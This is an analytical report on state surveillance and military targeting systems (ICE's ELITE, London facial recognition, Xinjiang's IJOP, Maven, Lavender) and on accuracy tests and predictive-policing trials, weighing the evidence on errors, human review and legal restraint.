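*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that every ICE deportation officer gets a phone with ELITE installed. One officer said new recruits could open the app before the agency had finished their background checks. Matthew Elliston, an ICE assistant director, said at a trade show that agents could now access data on 20 million people and do work in 10 to 15 minutes that once took hours, according to *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People*, a Latin Times article relaying 404 Media's account.

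The best evidence of how officers use ELITE comes from Woodburn, a largely Latino town in Oregon where ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers on 30 October 2025. Officers testified that the app plots people with an "immigration nexus", and that they used it to find areas where many such people live. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that the Portland field office sent agents to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich". They ran number plates until they found a white van listed as belonging to someone on a target list, then followed it without confirming who was driving. An officer photographed one woman and ran her face through another app, Mobile Fortify, which returned a possible match. A second photograph of her returned a different person. One agent said his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

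An officer whom the court identified only as J.B. testified that ELITE could be wrong even when it showed complete certainty. "The app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong," he said, according to The Daily Beast, adding that officers still had to do their own checks. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai was also troubled by the accurate addresses. An immigration nexus could mean any past dealing with the immigration authorities, so the map could lead agents to the home of someone who had since become a citizen.

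Palantir (2026) gave a different account in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. It described ELITE's purpose as "identifying the location of known foreign nationals who meet criteria for removal", for example people with final deportation orders, and denied that the tool was for finding places where many potential detainees might live. It also said it was not building a master database across federal departments, and that its platforms permanently log everything users do. Palantir may well be describing the purpose accurately, but a map that shows one target's address can also show who else is nearby. Elliston advertised this feature, and the testimony suggests that agents used it. EFF replied that Palantir had named no specific legal basis for using Medicaid data in this way.

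In December 2025 a federal judge allowed health officials to give ICE certain Medicaid data, such as home addresses, on immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and ICE passed it on to Palantir. By July, after ICE was supposed to have deleted the file, half a dozen users still had copies, and an ICE official said he could not promise that the agency had found every copy, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Palantir said it had purged the data on the government's instruction. Government lawyers said staff had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat. A log inside Palantir's platform would probably not have recorded that.

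A person on ELITE's map has no obvious way to find out that they are on it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues saw no clear sign that ICE had notified anyone or let them correct their data, and Loftus reported that the government had never published the privacy assessment the law requires. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, exempts ELITE from the stricter federal rules for high-impact AI on the grounds that it is a tool for tidying up addresses.

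In practice, people can object only after an arrest. The woman the officer had photographed petitioned a court on the day of her arrest. ICE released her within five days, and her case became a class action. In February 2026 Kasubhai barred agents in Oregon from arresting immigrants without a warrant unless they first establish that the person is likely to escape before they can get one. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order limits arrests but does not require ICE to correct an address or disclose a score. Getting help from a court also depended on finding a lawyer. Immigration attorneys reached only five of the people arrested in the Woodburn raid, and all five were released, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025).

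### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police put cameras on vans, and more recently on lampposts, and film everyone who walks past. Software compares each face with a watchlist of people who are wanted by the police or under court-imposed conditions. The system deletes the image if there is no match, and otherwise alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces with live facial recognition in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said in a Metropolitan Police statement that there were 12 false alerts that year. The force's last annual report, which covers the twelve months to September 2025, counted about 2,000 alerts, 10 of them false, and 962 arrests. More than a quarter of those arrests were of people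 involved in violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

The share of alerts that are false is a better measure of facial recognition than the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert. For the Metropolitan Police, about 0.5% of alerts are false, which is a good result. The police prefer to cite false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which comes to 0.0003%, but this rate would be tiny even for a useless system, because hardly anybody who walks past is on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got a single alert, which was false. That is also 0.0003% of faces scanned, although 100% of the alerts were false.

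Even so, eight of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the force called the sample very small and the imbalances "not statistically significant". Whether the force was right about significance depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. If the share was 13.5%, about the same as in London's population, eight or more out of ten would happen about once in 260,000 such years. But the police choose where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, and both choices affect who is at risk. If the share was 40%, the result would happen about once in 80 years, and if it was half, about once in 18. Only the last of these would not be significant at the usual 5% level, so the force's claim holds only if at least about half of the people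 at risk were Black. Researchers would need controlled tests to settle whether the software itself errs more often on some faces.

The force also says the cameras reduce crime. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that police made 173 arrests during a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. The fall is weak evidence that the cameras work, because the police chose Croydon partly for its high crime, and crime tends to fall anyway in places chosen when it is unusually high. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes that London as a whole had also recorded its lowest murder rate, which the police credited partly to facial recognition. Without figures from similar areas that had no cameras,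 nobody can tell how much of Croydon's fall the cameras caused.

Signs warn people that cameras are running, and those who object can take another route if they see the signs in time. Anyone stopped by mistake can explain, complain to the force or sue. Shaun Thompson, a community worker stopped in 2024 after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court. In 2026 the court found the policy lawful.

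### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to gather data about the region's people, who include about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The platform flags people it rates as a threat. Its data comes from face-recognition cameras, devices that detect phones over wifi, police checkpoints, bank records and home visits, according to SecurityWeek.

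In early 2018 Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation, obtained a copy of the app that officials use to send data to the platform and receive its instructions. It spent 14 months working with Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app, turning the finished program back into readable code, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App*. The code contains the forms that officers fill in, the categories they choose from and the tasks that the platform can send them, but not the data on the police servers or the rules those servers use to pick people out.

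Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined a police app used in Xinjiang. The app's forms asked for details as minor as the colour of a person's car and their height to the centimetre. Officials were to pay special attention to 36 types of people, including those who rarely spoke to their neighbours and those who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The app also treated 51 network tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp and many services for getting round censorship. The system flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, had stopped using a smartphone or had left their home district without permission. If someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person, the platform could send a nearby officer to question the buyer and record whether the case needed further investigation.

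Most of this behaviour was legal, so it is hard to define an error. The police may be wrong to treat a man as dangerous even if the platform correctly detected that he had stopped using his phone.

Later leaks showed what happened to the people the app flagged, which its code could not show. According to a bulletin in the China Cables, internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and put another 706 under criminal detention. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. The list mentioned terrorism or extremism in only about a tenth of the cases.

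The Xinjiang Police Files, which a group of news organisations published in 2022, added photographs of detainees and internal instructions for guards. Adrian Zenz, the researcher who received the files, estimated from them that more than 12% of adults in one county had been in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. This shows the scale of detention there, but not how many detainees the platform flagged and how many the police chose by other means. China called the China Cables a fabrication and says the camps were vocational schools that have since closed. These leaks describe events from several years ago, so they are weak evidence of how the platform works now.

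Officials sent people to the camps without charge, trial or a lawyer. The detainees could not see what data the platform held on them, and asking would have been risky because the same officials decided whom to detain.

### The errors that nobody counts

An investigator can learn how often a system is wrong only by checking a representative sample of the people it flagged and the people it did not flag, and none of these sources allows that. Leaked manuals and code show what a tool can do, but give little evidence of how often people use each part. Testimony under oath is stronger evidence of what officers did, because the other side can question them, but in the Oregon case it comes from only a few officers. J.B. could say that an address scored at 100 might be false, but not how many of those addresses were.

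London's police count every alert, so their figures can help measure false alarms. Neither alert nor arrest figures can show how many wanted people walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, because nobody knows those people were there. Testers can estimate that number by putting volunteers on a mock watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

Elliston said that Palantir's technology had raised ICE's success in locating targets from about 27% to nearly 80%, but it is hard to know how much of that increase came from the technology. ICE added more than 12,000 employees around the time ELITE appeared, and it may also have begun to choose people who were easier to find. Elliston did not say what counted as a success, and an officer who reaches the right address can still have no lawful ground for an arrest. ICE could have learned more by giving ELITE to some field offices a few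 months before others and comparing their results, including wrongful stops.

### Scale, purpose and legal restraint

The totals are hard to compare because they count different things. ICE's 20 million is the number of people whose records agents can search. London's 3.5 million is the number of scans, so a daily commuter is counted many times. Xinjiang's 13 million is an entire population under surveillance. Comparing how many people were detained is more informative. In one week, officials in southern Xinjiang sent about fifteen times as many people to camps as London's police arrested using facial recognition in all of 2025.

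These systems differ more in purpose than in technology. London's police choose whom to look for before they switch on the cameras, and can usually give a reason for each name. ICE also keeps target lists, but in Woodburn agents used the map to choose a place and then looked for people to arrest there. In Xinjiang the authorities screened the whole population and treated ordinary habits as grounds for suspicion. More accurate face matching would spare some Londoners a mistaken stop, but more accurate records in Xinjiang would have helped the police detain more people for lawful behaviour.

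Legal restraint follows roughly the same order, though a court approved London's system and objected to ICE's conduct in Oregon. Both courts could examine what officials had done and rule against them. Judge Kasubhai made ICE officers testify in person and ordered the agency to report every 30 days on its warrantless arrests in Oregon. People held in the Xinjiang camps could not ask a judge for similar review.

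## Military targeting systems observed in use

Armies use software much like ICE's to combine records and rank leads, but a person on a military target list has no chance to explain or appeal before a strike. Secrecy makes these systems harder to study than police systems. Outsiders learn about them mostly from demonstrations, officers' speeches, anonymous officials and investigations of strikes that killed civilians.

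### Maven through the targeting cycle

The Maven Smart System detects objects, combines intelligence and ranks weapons before a person looks at the result. The Pentagon has shown parts of the system in public demonstrations, but outsiders cannot verify its claim that a person properly weighs each target before a strike.

The cycle begins with drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

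Computer-vision models scan the imagery and draw a yellow box around each potential target, and analysts check the labels. The models can perform worse when conditions change. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that refined Maven through its exercises, noticed that changes in the weather had degraded one algorithm and worked with the developers to improve it.

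Maven then puts the detections on one map with other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Analysts can use language models to query this material in plain English and to look for patterns across thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's vision models, claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS took the claim from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and nobody has published measurements to support it.

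A detection, or a site already in an intelligence database, becomes a nominated target when a person or software proposes it for attack. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks a detection and starts the process. The Washington Post, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that in Iran the system itself suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. These accounts are compatible, because software can rank a list that staff have loaded without finding anything new. No public record shows how many of the targets in Iran were found by the software and how many were entered by people.

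For each target, Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons to hit it, based on time to strike, distance and fuel. According to The Decoder, the Guardian reported that the system also factors in stockpiles and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The claim about legal reasoning matters most and has the least public evidence behind it. A military lawyer who is given a finished justification might examine a target less closely than one who has to write it.

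The software passes the request up the chain of command for a person to approve. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. He didn't say how long people take to make those decisions. After the strike, drones and satellites send back new images, which can confirm that a building has collapsed but rarely show who was inside. Analysts use the images to examine the damage and can store their assessment in Maven.

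Probasco's team interviewed soldiers and contractors and attended an exercise in June 2023, so it had a better view than most outsiders. CSIS relied partly on documents that Palantir has not published, and neither group observed Maven in a war.

### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

Many accounts of Maven's speed say that a cell of about 20 people using it matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from Probasco, who based it on the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises and did not attribute statements to individual interviewees. CSIS repeated it in her words, so the two sources count as one piece of evidence. Probasco did not explain whether the two headcounts cover the same jobs. At least 21 companies helped develop the system used in the exercises, so the count of 20 may leave out many people whose work the cell relied on.

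The other figure is 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency ran part of Maven, told a conference in May 2025 that Army leaders had "a new vision" of units making 1,000 high-quality decisions in one hour, according to Breaking Defense (2025). He meant decisions to choose or dismiss targets, and he was describing a goal. Probasco had described the same hope in nearly the same words nine months earlier. Whitworth reported a more modest result from a recent exercise, in which one targeting cell cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes.

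The two figures come from different settings, but together they illustrate how little time such a pace would leave for human review. If twenty people divided 1,000 recommendations among themselves over an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each reviewer if two had to check it. A reviewer could dismiss an obvious mistake in that time, but could hardly find out whether a building had changed hands since the last satellite pass.

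The American campaign in Iran ran well below that rate, with US forces striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock could have given each target nearly 29 minutes. The military has not said how many people reviewed the targets or for how long, and it prepared many of the targets before the war began. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of strikes alone did not force reviewers to rush. If they did rush, commanders had probably assigned too few reviewers or allowed too little time.

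### The campaign in Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the White House as saying that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, in line with a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

Officials have confirmed that they used AI, and many press accounts place Maven at the centre of the campaign. It is less clear how much of the campaign's pace Maven explains. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wrote that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but linked the figure to a Reuters article dated 20 March, when the campaign was less than three weeks old and had probably not reached that total. CSIS calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was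 possible before Maven, but gives no baseline. The number of aircraft and missiles within range also limits how many targets an army can hit, whatever software it uses. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that the campaign's scale and pace were new, but AI targeting was not. Several armies, including those of China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain, had already brought AI into their targeting.

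### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The Guard's navy still used other buildings on the block, and these were lawful targets, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

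According to the first leaks, the strike on the school was caused by old data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, said the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. An official told The Intercept (2026) that Central Command had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had a football pitch and play markings a year later. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, unless the officials' images were older than reported or somebody misread them.

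An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that Central Command staff entered the site into Maven with that old classification, and that it then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists took staff hours in earlier wars, but much of that work took several minutes before the attack on Iran. The officials said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called Bloomberg's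 account inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*.

Three of CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, but that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". In Bloomberg's account, staff trusted the software to warn them and it did not. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a separate program from Maven, or if the people who saw them did not approve the list. Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught anomalies, so an automatic check of this kind was probably feasible before the war.

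On this evidence, the school was listed as a naval base because people had classified the site that way years earlier and never corrected the entry, not because AI misidentified it. Militaries made such errors before they had AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used maps and databases that did not show its new address. At Minab, Maven probably reduced the time and attention that people gave to the bad entry before the launch.

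Other decisions had the same effect, and nobody has separated their effects. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which gave staff less time to finalize the target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for limiting civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those units reviewed the Minab site, though such reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

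Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (March 2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". It reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, but prosecutors could eventually use it in international courts, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The attacking state has the duty to verify a target, so the mission's finding does not depend on whether the error began with software or a person.

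The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could settle some of this. Officials said it had been all but complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unreleased in late November, according to Banner and Backbone. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but this would have little effect while officials say the investigation is still open.

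### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza gives a review time and an error rate, both from anonymous sources. Neither figure is available for Iran.

Israel's military used the Gospel mainly to recommend buildings and other structures for attack, according to a November 2023 investigation by the linked Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. On its website that month, the military described the Gospel as a tool that rapidly extracts intelligence and produces a recommendation for an analyst, who makes a separate identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview earlier that year that Israel once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting.

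In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, in +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or changing phones often, could raise the score. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, where the military often bombed him.

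According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names early in the war and judged about 90% of them correct. The military then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, who had little or no connection to an armed group. That figure is not a count of the people Israel killed, who also included targets' relatives and neighbours. The officers said that in the first weeks commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, so a more accurate list would not have protected those civilians.

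The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said it was not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military and the six officers agree that the database existed and informed targeting, but disagree about whether its output served as a target list and how much anyone checked it. The officers' accounts are good evidence of what they and their colleagues did, and are less likely to be invented because they describe practices that could incriminate the officers. But the six cannot speak for every unit, and no one has published the sample behind the 10% figure.

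In the published accounts of Iran, Maven dealt mostly with places and objects. This makes it closer to the Gospel than to Lavender, though commentators often group it with Lavender. Lavender is more like the platform in Xinjiang, since both flagged people as dangerous based on their habits. Palantir denies building either Israeli system, Lavender or the Gospel, according to another edition of Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*.

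### Microsoft withdraws some services

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there.

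Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. It had reviewed its own business records, not the customer's files.

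A supplier can therefore limit what a state does with its product, even during a war and without a court order. But Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what its customer was doing, and after months of protest by its staff. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Storage is easier to replace than an integration platform, so a company like Palantir would have much more power over a customer at war.

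### Fewer mistakes or more strikes

Supporters of AI targeting say that officers who can see more make fewer fatal mistakes. Probasco described targeting without Maven as manual work with many chances for error, and CSIS claims that Maven speeds decisions without weakening judgement, though it cites no measurement of judgement. People also make fatal mistakes without this speed. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. The school in Minab might have survived if software had connected the analyst's 2019 note to the targeting database.

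Critics answer that armies use the time they save to make more strikes. Both sides can be right, because total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes times the average deaths per strike. For example, an army that makes 100 strikes and kills an average of 0.4 civilians in each kills 40 in all. If new software halves the deaths per strike and the army responds by making 300 strikes, 60 civilians die. The software might still save lives overall if the extra strikes shorten the war or replace heavier bombardment.

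Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces over the preceding two years and 153 over the following two. Civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, according to Banner and Backbone, citing The Intercept. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. Better information should lower that rate, but Maven may not be the reason it rose. In the same period the United States loosened its targeting rules, moved approval further down the chain of command and declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Any of these changes could have contributed to these increases.

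Better records could settle much of the argument. For each strike, investigators would need to know whether software or a person nominated the target, how old the intelligence was, how long each reviewer spent on the nomination, and how many civilians died, according to people who had visited the site or interviewed survivors. They would also need records of the nominations that reviewers rejected and the strikes that officers cancelled after Maven showed civilians nearby. If reviewers reject almost nothing, the nominations may be excellent or nobody may be checking them. Outside analysts could find out which by re-examining a random sample. As with ELITE, researchers could also compare units that received Maven at different times, provided the units fought under the same rules.

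In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) urged legislators to question defence officials about AI targeting and protections for civilians. Hudson wants a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Some of the data needed for this scrutiny may already exist. Palantir told the EFF, in its letter about ELITE, that its platforms permanently log everything users do. If that holds for Maven, the Pentagon can look up how long each person spent on the Minab file before approving it.

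## Tests and experiments on accuracy, human judgement and escalation

In a test, researchers know the right answers in advance, so they can count how many wanted people the cameras miss and how many bad recommendations people accept.

### How often face matching goes wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, runs the best-known comparison of face-matching software. Testers record how often an algorithm misses someone whose photo is in the database and how often it returns a match for someone whose photo is not. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

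The leading algorithms make few mistakes on photographs like these. In 2024 one from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting that gave a false match in one search per thousand, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its own algorithm ranked among the best in NIST's newest round. But a police force can't tell from a high ranking how many errors to expect from its street cameras, because NIST's main collection consists of well-controlled portraits, while people on a street wear hats, look away and walk through shadow.

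A false match in every thousand searches would also be far too many for a crowd. Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, of which 100 belong to wanted people. The software catches 90% of those and raises an alert for one innocent face in 10,000. That gives 90 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so slightly fewer than half the alerts are right. If the software instead raises an alert for one innocent face in 1,000, there are about 1,000 false alerts, and only about 8% of alerts are right. Catching all 100 wanted people would raise that to about 9%. When nearly everybody is innocent, the share of alerts that are right depends much more on the false-alert rate than on the share of wanted people caught.

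The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) comes closer to police work. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video from five police operations in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) each walked past the cameras about ten times. It ran the video through software from the Israeli company Corsight, with the volunteers' photographs mixed into about 180,000 police custody images. It then removed the volunteers' photographs and ran the video again, so any alert for a volunteer had to be false.

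The results depend on the match threshold (a higher number is stricter). The table below applies the laboratory's rates for a watchlist of 18,000 images to the same imaginary crowd, with 100 wanted people among 1,000,000 passers-by.

| Match threshold | Wanted people caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94 | about 1,200 | 7% |
| 50 | 92 | about 530 | 15% |
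| 55 | 89 | about 175 | 34% |
| 60 | 87 | about 50 | 63% |

Some police operations have used a threshold of 55. Lowering it to 50 would catch two or three more of the 100 wanted people but triple the false alerts.

A shorter watchlist also produces fewer false alerts, because it contains fewer faces that a passer-by might resemble. The laboratory expects a list of 1,800 images to produce a tenth as many. But if a force shortened its list at random, only a tenth as many people on it would pass the cameras, and the share of correct alerts would stay the same. To raise that share, the force would have to keep the people most likely to be nearby. London's police report a far lower rate of about one false alert per 300,000 faces, possibly because of different software, a stricter threshold or a shorter list.

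How fairly the software treats people depends partly on its threshold, which users can change. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups and judged the software equitable, but the volunteers set off only seven false alerts, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. At 50, the difference was significant. With an 18,000-image watchlist, a Black woman would set off a false alert about once in 375 passes, though the margin of error is wide. British police guidance suggests a rate below one in 1,000. At 40, with the full list of 180,000 images, Black women set off false alerts on 10% of their passes and white women on 0.2%.

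False alerts also fall repeatedly on the same people. The laboratory's published group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts at 55. Someone who resembles a person on the list may risk a false alert every time she walks past a camera, while most people never do.

The test probably overstates the software's accuracy somewhat. It took place on sunny days, and the organisers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones. Even so, the share of volunteers caught at a threshold of 55 varied from 84% to 93% between days. People who know the police want them and hide their faces would be harder to catch.

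Police also search stored photographs after a crime, for example to identify a face from a security camera. In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the laboratory's test of the software used for such searches of the Police National Database. At certain settings the software returned more wrong matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, as Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported.

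The version in use dated from 2020, and its maker had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office had already bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups, according to its *Summary* of the test, but the police had kept using the old version. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, learned of the bias only a week before it commented publicly, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

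### Whether predictions reduce crime

Predictive policing uses statistics to estimate where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. An accurate forecast may not reduce crime if officers have no useful way to act on it, so researchers have to measure crime as well as accuracy. Three American evaluations did so in the 2010s, with different results.

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built a model that estimated the risk of property crime in each block-sized area. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated it in 2014 for RAND, an American research institute. The trial paired similar districts and randomly chose three of the six to receive maps of high-risk blocks and overtime money for special operations there. The other three also ran overtime operations, but targeted places with recent property crime. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation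 of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) reports no statistical evidence that the forecasts had reduced crime.

The Los Angeles trial had a better result. In a 2015 paper, George Mohler and colleagues described choosing at random each day whether patrols would follow an algorithm's map or one drawn by the department's crime analysts. Across Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, the algorithm correctly forecast 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, a company that sold the method to police forces.

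Chicago tried to predict who would be involved in a shooting, instead of where crime would happen. Its Strategic Subject List began as a 2013 pilot that named 426 people the police considered most likely to be involved. The pilot was not a randomised trial, so RAND researchers compared those people with similar people who were not on the list. In 2016 they reported that people on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suspected that detectives had used the list to look for suspects after shootings.

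The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Shreveport study compared forecasts with hot-spot policing, which already sends officers to places where crime is concentrated. If the forecast and hot-spot maps mostly marked the same blocks, the forecasts could hardly have made much difference. The National Institute of Justice recommended that later trials check for this overlap and make sure that both groups put in the same effort. Shreveport's six districts were also too few to reveal a modest benefit. The Los Angeles team randomised days, which gave it many more comparisons from a few areas.

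Another difference is that a patrol can deter a burglary by spending time on the right street, but it is less obvious what an officer should do with the name of someone who might be shot. Together the three studies give some support to forecasting places, though it is thin because it comes from one trial by researchers with a financial interest in the method. They give no support to the idea that listing people protects them. Chicago dropped its list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020.

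### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false face match. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been tied to face-recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. A person was supposed to check the software's matches in such cases, so its accuracy was only part of the problem.

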